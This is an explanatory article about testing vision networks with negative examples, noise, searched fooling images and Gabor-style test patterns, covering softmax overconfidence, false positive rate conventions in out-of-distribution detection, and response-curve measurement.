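# Testing Vision Networks with Patterns and Noise, and Weighting Negative Examples

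## What vision networks learn, and what counts as a negative

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs a description of what the image shows, usually the name of an object or a set of labelled boxes. Developers mostly test these networks on pictures of the things they want recognised, such as birds for a bird classifier or streets with pedestrians for a pedestrian detector. These tests count the objects that the network misses or mixes up, but they can't count the times it reports an object that isn't there, because every picture contains one. To catch that error, developers need negative examples, which are images (or regions of an image, or pairs of an image and a question) in which the target object is absent. For a pedestrian detector, negatives include an empty street, a frame of random noise, a field of stripes and a plain black image.

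### From pixels to probabilities

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the classic design for vision, slides small filters over that grid. Each filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position.

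A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges in a greyscale image, but only those with the dark side on the left. Its response is 3 on a patch that runs from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right, and 0 on any evenly grey patch, however light or dark. On a patch that runs from white to black, the response is −3, but the usual next step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the filter misses that edge.

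Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each batch so that the output moves closer to the correct labels. The second layer of filters runs over the first layer's responses instead of over pixels, so it can detect arrangements of edges, and later layers build on those. The last layer computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features below it. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as a single score function from pixels to class scores.

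Logits have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into something that looks like probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

for K classes with logits z_1 to z_K. If a classifier for cats, dogs and horses computes the logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. The highest of these is the network's confidence. The division makes the probabilities add up to 100% for any image at all, including one with no cat, dog or horse in it, and the arithmetic allows a confidence close to 100% even for noise. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, add that softmax probabilities often match the network's real hit rate poorly, and tend to come out too high.

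### What the layers respond to

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It was trained on ImageNet, about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Interpretability researchers later sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families by what makes them respond. A neuron here is one filter together with its responses across the image.

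The first layer consists mainly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour changes to another. Gabor filters respond to a striped wave that fades out from its centre, so in practice they detect edges. The same two families filled the first layer of every other vision model these researchers had looked at. The Gabor filters mostly come in pairs, one the negative of the other. As the 3×3 example shows, this is useful because each filter detects the edges its partner misses. The second layer combines these pairs into units that respond to an edge of a given orientation whichever side is dark, and whose response hardly changes when the edge shifts a little.

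In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and the first detectors for tiny curves, corners and textures appear. The fourth layer has proper curve detectors, as well as units that respond to small circles, triangles, crude eyes or the absence of colour. It also contains the neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which respond where fine detail on one side turns into smooth texture on the other. That pattern helps to mark the boundary of an object, and boundary detectors in the fifth layer combine it with other cues. The fifth layer also has detectors for spirals, parting fur and very small heads. Neurons in later layers detect recognisable parts of objects. One responds to a snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a dog's head.

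People sorted these neurons into families, and the sorting is rough in places. Some families are categories of convenience, some neurons were inspected for only a few minutes, and many units in the fifth layer fit no short description. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the same layers with sparse autoencoders, which separate features that share neurons, on the premise that the neuron-by-neuron count had missed some curve detectors.

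The units in the early layers are hardly ever specific to an object. Stripes, curves and fur-like texture activate them whether or not an animal is in the image, and the third layer's line and curve units respond moderately even to an incomplete version of their pattern. This matters for negatives because an image with no object in it can still pass plenty of activity to the layers that compute the logits.

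### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier outputs one label for the whole image. An object detector must handle a variable number of objects, as *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) explains, and it outputs a box and a class for each. In the scheme that *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes, every candidate box has a set of class probabilities and an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object. Multiplying the objectness by a class probability gives the confidence, so an objectness of 0.9 and a "runway" probability of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72. One image can produce thousands of candidates, many of them overlapping. The detector removes duplicates and then drops every box below a confidence threshold.

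According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), developers usually set that threshold at the value that gives the detector its best score on familiar kinds of test images, without using unfamiliar ones.

Training directly teaches a detector to output nothing where there is no object. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) explains that when YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, predicts an object in a region without a labelled one, the training procedure penalises the prediction as a false positive. Every training image therefore supplies negatives automatically, in all the space between its objects, whereas a plain classifier gets nothing comparable. Most detectors score each class independently and output no explicit probability for background, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) points out, but Faster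 R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then labels them, does output one.

### No answer for "none of these"

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the University of Groningen lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines the closed-set assumption as treating the classes in the training, validation and test sets as the only ones that exist. If a network trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox, its softmax divides 100% of the probability between cat and dog because it has no other classes. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a classifier for cats, dogs and horses that assigns one of those three labels to every image in a test set that contains no animals.

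*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) states precisely what a closed-set classifier lacks. The classifier outputs the probability of each class *given* that the image belongs to one of the known classes. An open-world system also needs a score for whether the image belongs to a known class at all. The softmax doesn't provide that score, so people often substitute the network's confidence or some other measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities.

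Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it small pictures of clothes. A random picture of clothes got a higher uncertainty than a random digit about 97% of the time, but some of the clothes got almost no uncertainty.

Training on large amounts of background doesn't reliably stop detectors from giving unknown objects a known class. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites earlier work in which leading detectors often did this with high confidence. A distinction in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) helps to explain why. Background training covers "known unknowns", the things that appeared in the training images as negatives, but not things that never appeared. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), a detector drew a box around a giraffe and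 labelled it a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

Detectors also often output nothing when they meet the unfamiliar. Montoya and colleagues looked at a Faster R-CNN that had learned from driving scenes and found no box above the threshold in 59% of the unfamiliar images from one collection and 45% from another. For a version that had learned 20 everyday classes the shares were 27% and 36%. If the question is whether the network invents objects, an empty output is the right one. (For a car with a camel in front of it, it obviously isn't, and Montoya and colleagues complain that the usual scores overlook such omissions.)

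Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data, and in-distribution if it is the kind the network was trained for. They don't fully agree on where the border lies. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting OOD images, count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because its correct label is still "dog". The second view is more useful for studying false positives, because a network that labels a strange-looking dog "dog" has made no mistake. A useful OOD test image for a classifier therefore normally shows none of its classes.

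### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs a system on 1,000 images to find out how well it reports dogs. There is a dog in 200 of them, the positives, and none in the other 800, the negatives. The numbers are invented:

| | Dog in the image (200) | No dog in the image (800) |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a dog | 180 true positives | 40 false positives |
| System reports no dog | 20 false negatives | 760 true negatives |

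Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the system finds: 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts: 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of its positive reports that are correct: 180 of 220, or about 82%. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) gives the same definitions as formulas, with TP, FP, TN and FN for the four cells:

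- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Even with an FPR of 5%, nearly one in five positive reports here is wrong. A different mix of positives and negatives would change the precision.

A test set made only of dog pictures has no right-hand column. Recall stays at 90%, but precision rises to 100% and the FPR becomes zero divided by zero. A system that outputs "dog" for every image would get a perfect score on this test set.

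Whether an image is a negative depends on the question. A photo of a cat is a negative for "is there a dog?", but it is an ordinary in-distribution image for a classifier of cats and dogs. If that classifier calls the cat a dog, it has confused two classes it knows. A test set made only of known objects will reveal that error, but it won't reveal whether the classifier also reports a dog in a picture of static.

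The table is harder to fill in for object detectors. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) counts a correctly detected box as a true positive, any other detected box as a false positive, and an object without a box as a false negative. By this rule, a badly placed box on a real dog is a false positive. The paper doesn't count true negatives, and it's hard to see how it could, since an image has endless places where the detector drew no box. The FPR therefore has no denominator at the level of boxes. One solution is to score whole images instead. *DASH* (2025), a study of vision-language models reporting objects that aren't in an image, takes the highest confidence of any box as the probability that the image contains the object. Applying a threshold to that probability gives one yes or no per image, so all four cells of the table can be counted.

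### Two meanings of "false positive"

Research on OOD detection applies the same table to a different question, whether an image is familiar. The system scores each image and uses a threshold to decide whether to accept it as familiar. *In or Out?* (2023) sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. In-distribution inputs are the positives here, so each accepted OOD input is a false positive, and the share is called the FPR95. FPR99 uses a threshold that accepts 99% of in-distribution inputs, which generally lets in more OOD inputs too.

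Much of the field uses the opposite convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD images as positives because they are what the detector is meant to find, so a false positive is an in-distribution image flagged as OOD. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treated in-distribution images as positive, but Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, calls OOD samples positive but measures FPR at the point where 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified, as if in-distribution samples were the positives. Users of a software library may also adopt a convention without noticing. For example, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* maps OOD images to the positive class.

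The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different numbers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulates a detector that raises a false alarm on 46% of familiar images when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, but misses 80% of the unfamiliar ones when it accepts 95% of the familiar. Either number could appear in a paper as "FPR95". Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite each other but switch between the two definitions without explanation, and they propose separate names, FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each one uses. From here on, FPR95 means the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted, which is the relevant measure for a network that reports absent objects.

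In that sense, a noise image accepted as a dog and an empty garden reported to contain one are both false positives, because a known object is reported where there is none. Finding such errors requires testing the network with inputs far from its training data, where the closed-set assumption fails most plainly. It also requires giving ordinary negatives enough weight, both in the test set, where they determine what the measured precision means, and in training, where they change the model. The first task belongs mostly to research on OOD detection, and the second to the everyday work of building datasets.

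## Why a network can be confident about noise

If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0, its confidence in the first class is e^10 (about 22,026) divided by 22,026 + 999, or 96%. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a logit of −90 for one class and −100 for the others also gives 96%. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get a high confidence if it matches one of them a little less badly.

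A small increase in the top class's lead over the other scores can raise a network's confidence from low to nearly certain. With 1,000 classes and the other 999 scores tied, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 13%, a lead of 7 gives 52% and a lead of 10 gives 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) use this fast growth to explain why networks rarely spread their probabilities evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. But it doesn't explain why noise gives any class a lead.

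### Scaling an input up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for one large family of networks, a big enough input almost always produces such a lead. The family uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof runs as follows:

1. Once it is settled which responses ReLU sets to zero, only multiplication and addition remain, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A different pattern of zeros gives different weights. The network thus divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one fixed set of weighted sums in each. This is what "piecewise linear" means.
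2. Multiply every pixel of an image by a growing factor α. The input moves along a straight line away from the all-zero image. A straight line that leaves one of these regions can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k is a weighted sum of the original pixels and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest s_k pulls away from all the others, and its lead grows without limit as α grows.
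4. The softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

Suppose two classes have logits 0.3α and 0.1α + 2. At α = 10 the logits are equal and the confidence is 50%. At α = 20 the first class leads by 2 and the confidence is 88%, and at α = 40 it leads by 6 and the confidence is 99.8%.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest s_k, which is why the theorem holds for "almost" every direction. It covers convolutional networks with the usual kinds of pooling. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the largest logit's lead still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence falls far from the data in radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design whose units respond only near stored training examples. Far from those examples the responses fade and the softmax gives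 every class about the same probability, so the softmax alone doesn't cause the overconfidence.

Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the proof doesn't cover them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured growth on both sides in a GELU network, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

### Pixels have limits

No pixel can be brighter than white, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the inputs in the theorem soon stop being images. Hein and colleagues concede this limitation and ran an experiment to see how much it matters. They generated random noise images and looked for the smallest scaling factor α that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs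 in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

They then clipped the scaled images to the range from 0 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values hit the maximum, so the result is mostly white with darker specks. These are valid images that the theorem doesn't cover, but each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Training on noise can lower that share. Because they tuned the factor to each image, the experiment already involves a mild form of search.

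By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs usually moved towards a cautious constant as inputs drifted further from the training data. These inputs included rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. For a classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data, which is the best guess available without looking at the image. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks they examined, the signal from unfamiliar images shrank in the later layers because it overlapped less with the patterns that the weights pick out, leaving mostly the networks' built-in constants.

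The two results are compatible because one involves making an input very large, whereas Kang and colleagues used inputs of ordinary size and assumed a limit on size in their theoretical analysis. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately altered to mislead a network. Neither result predicts how a particular network will respond to a particular field of stripes, so finding out requires a test.

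Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, weakens the scaling argument further. It rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, which cancels most of the effect of a larger input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks, one such step keeps the expected output within a bound, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The paper's experimental results with small real networks were consistent with this. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a lead of 10 is enough for 96%.

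### Noise drawn at random

The most direct experiment is to give a network generated noise and record its confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST that misread 1.7% of new digits. Its average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, where each pixel is an independent draw from a bell curve, and 83% on uniform noise, where every brightness is equally likely. On the digits it misread, its average confidence was 86%.

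Most real digits got an even higher confidence than the noise. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen Gaussian noise image about 90% of the time, and higher than a uniform noise image 99% of the time. The confidence is useless as a probability here, but rejecting images below a high threshold would still remove much of the noise.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed 10,000 Gaussian noise images to several digit classifiers and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. A network with piecewise linear units made an error on 98% of the images, with an average confidence of 93%. When they replaced its softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%. A linear classifier with no hidden layers made errors on 60%, so the problem doesn't require a deep network. An RBF network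 made no errors.

The false positives were spread unevenly across classes. The piecewise linear network labelled 45% of its false positives as fives and none as eights. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified half of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, horses or trucks. A tester who counts false positives in only one class could therefore miss the problem entirely. However, the noise had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If pixels are supposed to run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the noise values fall outside that range, which makes the noise more extreme than any static a screen could show.

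Networks trained on ImageNet seemed less confident about noise in a small demonstration that used a single image. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) gave five of them the same Gaussian noise image, this time centred on mid-grey. The networks answered poncho (32% confidence), chain-link fence (31%), chain mail (29%), cardigan (12%) and window screen (5%). Most of these have a fine repeated texture, which fits what the early layers detect. A confidence of 30% is about 300 times what an even split over 1,000 classes would give, but a threshold of 50% would have rejected all five answers.

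### Images found by search

A tester can keep changing an image until the network's confidence rises, instead of using noise unchanged. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with LeNet, a small digit classifier, and AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher confidence for any class than it gave the stored image for that class, the copy replaces the stored image. They represented images in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel is a separate number, so the images look like static. In the indirect version, a small auxiliary network calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which produces symmetrical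 and repeating patterns.

The second method, gradient ascent, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the probability of a chosen class, rather than changing pixels at random. It changes the image slightly in the calculated direction, then repeats the process.

Within 200 generations, both versions of the evolutionary algorithm produced images that look nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, which was harder, the static had a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images with a confidence of 99.99%.

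People couldn't name the patterned images unprompted, but the labels often made sense once they saw them. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. A network that relied on an object's overall shape should have become more confident.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier can be confident about noise because it learns only the boundaries between classes. It assigns every possible image to some class, so the region it labels "baseball" is vastly larger than the part baseball photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high confidence even if it is far from any photograph.

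Several networks shared some of the weaknesses that the search exploited. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for about 64% of the images evolved to fool either one. Both were at least 99% confident for only 6%.

### Random and searched noise on the same networks

Hein and colleagues measured both on the same four networks. Their random noise was slightly blurred. For the searched noise, they started from such an image and let a gradient method change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence:

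| Training data | Familiar test images | Random noise | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 61% | 100% |

If a network confidently labels 50 of 1,000 random noise images, it will probably do the same with about 5% of further noise of that kind. This estimate doesn't apply to other noise or other networks. The MNIST figure here is 46%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel got 91% and 83% with a different network and unblurred noise. A network's average confidence about noise also doesn't determine how much noise is mistaken for real images. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident about noise than the CIFAR-10 network, but its FPR95 was higher (93% against 82%) because it was also less confident about real photographs.

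An image found by search proves that the network can be confidently wrong about an image with no object in it, but it doesn't show how often a faulty camera would produce such an image. Search is the right test if someone might attack the system, because good results on random noise don't show that the network would withstand an attack. The MNIST network in the table had an FPR95 of zero on random noise and 100% on noise found by search. A failed search isn't very reassuring either, since a longer one may succeed.

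### A few real pixels

A search can also remove pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and masked pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. They were looking for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the confidence above a threshold. They use "overinterpretation" to mean a network finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

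On average, less than 5% of an image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, was enough for 99% confidence. One network was 92.5% accurate both on whole images and on images masked down to 5% of their pixels. Four people who tried to classify similar masked images got 19% right, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at whole images. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the network's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. So this result also depends on searching for which pixels to keep, even though every remaining pixel is real and unaltered.

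For an ImageNet network, a faster version of the search found that 9% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. This matters for ordinary negatives as well as noise, because a street scene without a traffic light may still contain that kind of sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels carry real statistical signals rather than reflecting a quirk of one network. They trained new networks on only the 5% images, and these networks were about 92% to 95% accurate on test images masked in the same way. Some of that accuracy could come from the selection itself, since the first network's answer guided the choice of pixels in the test images. Also, the pixels that were enough for one trained network to classify an image were usually not enough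 for another. A second network of the same design labelled only 26% of the masked images correctly, against 95% for the first.

### What newer work adds

The noise and search experiments above date from 2014 to 2020. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is convolutional, while ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them with the architecture used in language models.

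With the original settings, they nearly reproduced the original AlexNet results. When they allowed the static search 50,000 tries per class instead of 8,000, AlexNet's median confidence rose from 26% to 99.9%. So the apparent resistance to static on ImageNet in the older study was largely due to its short search. ResNet-50 was more resistant, with a median confidence of 80% after the longer search, while ViT-B/16 reached 95% after the shorter one.

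Gupta and colleagues also tested a much cruder method, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the pixels changed (roughly 630 pixels for ResNet-50). ResNet-50's mean confidence was lower, at 80%, so the method worked somewhat less well on some classes than the median suggests. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool, even though it uses GELU and layer normalisation and so falls outside the ReLU theorem.

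*Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) automated the search by training a second network, a generator, to produce images that a fixed classifier labels with near-perfect confidence. The method worked for every class of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. The results are weak evidence about large current models, because the classifiers were simple convolutional networks and the paper shows sample images without measuring how often the method succeeds.

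*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) offers better evidence on large models. Kelly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the top label in 15 ImageNet classifiers, some with around a billion parameters. Three older Inception models needed about 24% of the image, while the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models needed about 5%. This test is less strict than the one in the overinterpretation study, because the label only has to stay on top, even if its confidence is low. Kelly and colleagues note that large models may be overfitted to tiny details, or may simply cope better with an image that is mostly blank.

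*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a finding that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration tests normally use images that belong to one of the classes, so a good score doesn't tell us how confident a model will be about a black square with coloured dots, for which every label is wrong.

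## Designing test patterns from the features a network has learned

Even in pure black and white there are 2^50,176 different images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. A tester can try only a few of them, and the network's own early filters help to choose which. The procedure has four steps:

1. Inspect the filters in the first layer and note the orientation, stripe spacing and colours that suit each one.
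2. Draw patterns that match, then vary one property at a time, such as orientation, spacing or contrast.
3. Record how strongly a filter, or a unit in a later layer, responds to each pattern.
4. Run the same patterns through the whole network and check whether the final output changes, compared with a plain grey image of the same average brightness.

The last step matters most, because a false positive is an error in the output, and a filter can respond strongly without causing one.

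Convolutional networks are quick to inspect. *The Shape of Events* (2026) shows pictures of all 64 first-layer filters in ResNet-34, an image classifier. Some are striped like Gabor filters, so a tester can read the angle and spacing from the picture. But the filters depend on training as well as on the network's design, so a tester has to inspect the network under test rather than another version of it. The paper measured how closely the filters' red, green and blue weights match, and found a correlation of 0.55 in the ordinary version of ResNet-34 and 0.75 in a version that learned only from another network's output probabilities. Grey stripes should therefore suit the second version's filters better.

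### One filter worked by hand

The vertical-edge filter from the first section has three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), so its response is the sum of the three pixels on the right minus the sum of the three on the left:

| Pattern | Response before negative values become zero |
|---|---|
| Flat grey, any brightness | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 |
| Vertical edge, black to white | 3 |
| Vertical stripes two pixels wide | 3 or −3 at every position |
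| Vertical stripes one pixel wide | 0 |
| Independent uniform noise | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71 |

The filter's left and right columns are two pixels apart. With stripes two pixels wide, one column is always on black and the other on white, so the response is as large as it can be. With one-pixel stripes, both columns are always on the same colour and cancel out.

In uniform noise between 0 and 1, each pixel has a variance of 1/12. The edge filter's response depends on six pixels, so its standard deviation is √(6/12), or about 0.71. Only one noise patch in 720 gives a response of 2 or more, so about 68 of the filter's 49,284 positions in a 224×224 image reach that level, scattered at random. Two-pixel stripes give a response of 3 at half of all positions, lined up in columns. Later layers detect lines by combining edge responses that lie in a row, and the scattered responses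 from noise rarely line up.

White noise alone is therefore a weak test of this filter and of the features built on it. (It still belongs in a test, since some of the digit classifiers described earlier were more than 90% confident about noise.)

Spacing matters just as much. A tester who drew only one-pixel stripes, the finest that a pixel grid can hold, would get no response from this filter and might conclude that stripes are harmless. For smooth stripes that vary like a sine wave between black and white, the largest response at any alignment is

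R = sin(a) · (1 + 2·cos(b)), with a = 360°·cos(θ)/P and b = 360°·sin(θ)/P

where P is the period (the distance in pixels from one white stripe to the next) and θ is the tilt away from vertical. Upright stripes give 0 at a period of 2 pixels, 3.0 at 4, 2.1 at 8 and 1.1 at 16. If the period stays at 4, tilting the stripes lowers the response from 3.0 to 2.4 at 30°, 1.7 at 45°, 1.0 at 60° and 0 at 90°. Halving the contrast halves the response.

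### Drawing Gabor patterns

Real first-layer filters are usually bigger. AlexNet's 96 filters, for example, measure 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. A Gabor pattern matches the striped ones better than an edge does, and its formula has a separate number for each property that a tester might want to vary. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, a study of vision transformers, use this version:

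G(x, y) = c · cos(2πf·u + φ) · exp(−((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / (2σ²))

u = (x − x₀)·cos(θ) + (y − y₀)·sin(θ)

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre (x₀, y₀). The orientation is θ, and θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The frequency f is the number of stripe periods per unit of distance, so f = 0.25 per pixel means a period of 4 pixels. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways, and a phase of 180° swaps light and dark. The width σ sets how quickly the stripes fade. They have 61% of their full contrast at a distance of σ from the centre and about 1% at 3σ. The contrast c runs from 0 to 1.

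A tester can turn G into pixel values with 0.5 + 0.5·G, which leaves mid-grey where the stripes have faded. The fading is useful because a striped square with sharp borders would add four extra edges. Leaving out the exponential gives a grating, which fills the whole image with stripes.

The pattern should exactly match the network's input size. If the software shrinks the image first, the spacing changes and the finest stripes may blur into grey. Very faint patterns can also be lost, because an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels of brightness per colour. Cai, Yin and colleagues (*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, 2025) tested contrasts as low as 0.1% and had to modify their networks to accept finer brightness steps.

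### Measuring response curves

A response curve plots a unit's response against one property of the pattern while the others stay fixed. The figures for the 3×3 filter above form two such curves, one for spacing and one for orientation. Neuroscientists have long used gratings to plot these curves for cells in the visual cortex, and much of their method also applies to network units.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) followed this procedure step by step with networks that model the visual cortex of mice. It tested every combination of orientation, phase and spacing, then averaged the responses over phase and spacing to get each unit's orientation curve. It plotted response against spacing at the orientation that gave the strongest response, and response against phase at the best orientation and spacing. It tested contrast last, at the same orientation and spacing. Units with the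 same best orientation and spacing shared one set of contrast images, which avoided many repeated runs.

Averaging a filter's responses over phase can hide a strong response, because positive and negative values cancel. Our 3×3 filter responds to two-pixel stripes with 3 at half of the alignments and −3 at the other half, so a plain average would be 0. Mohan and colleagues avoid this by squaring the responses, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 3. They use 720 images, one for each combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five spacings.

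They also check whether a unit's apparent selectivity could be due to chance, since an irregular response curve has a highest point even if the unit's response doesn't depend on orientation. They shuffle the orientation labels many times and count a unit as selective only if its score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled scores. They choose the best of five spacings for each unit, so they do the same for each shuffle. Otherwise, choosing the best spacing would be enough to make some units look tuned.

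Cai and colleagues measured whole networks instead of single units. They tested 45 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for other systems to use. Each test compared a pattern, such as a Gabor pattern or noise limited to one range of spacings, with a uniform grey image. The score was the angle between the two lists of features divided by 180°, so lists pointing in the same direction scored 0 and lists at right angles scored 0.5.

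The scores of some encoders, including OpenCLIP and SAM-2, rose and fell irregularly as the stripes became finer. Coloured patterns tended to give less regular results than grey ones, and all the encoders became less sensitive as the image got darker. Variants within one family also differed a lot, with no apparent connection to their size. A tester therefore can't measure two stripe spacings and guess the results for those between, or test one variant and assume the others behave the same way.

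Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* that the result also depends on what the tester records. They assemble ten tests from vision science, mostly with Gabor patterns, noise and coloured patches, and ask where in the network to read the response and how to combine many units into one number. The raw pixels already hold all the information, so if a tester trains an elaborate classifier on a layer's responses, a good score may be due to the classifier. This is a serious difficulty for research that compares networks with brains, but a smaller one for false positives, where what counts is the network's own final output at the threshold used in deployment.

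### Drawn curves in InceptionV1

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied example of neurons tested with drawn patterns. Ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Researchers drew simple curves, varied their orientation and radius, and recorded each neuron's response. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Photographs rarely contain such clean curves, and the neuron the researchers studied most closely was active at only about 11% of image positions.

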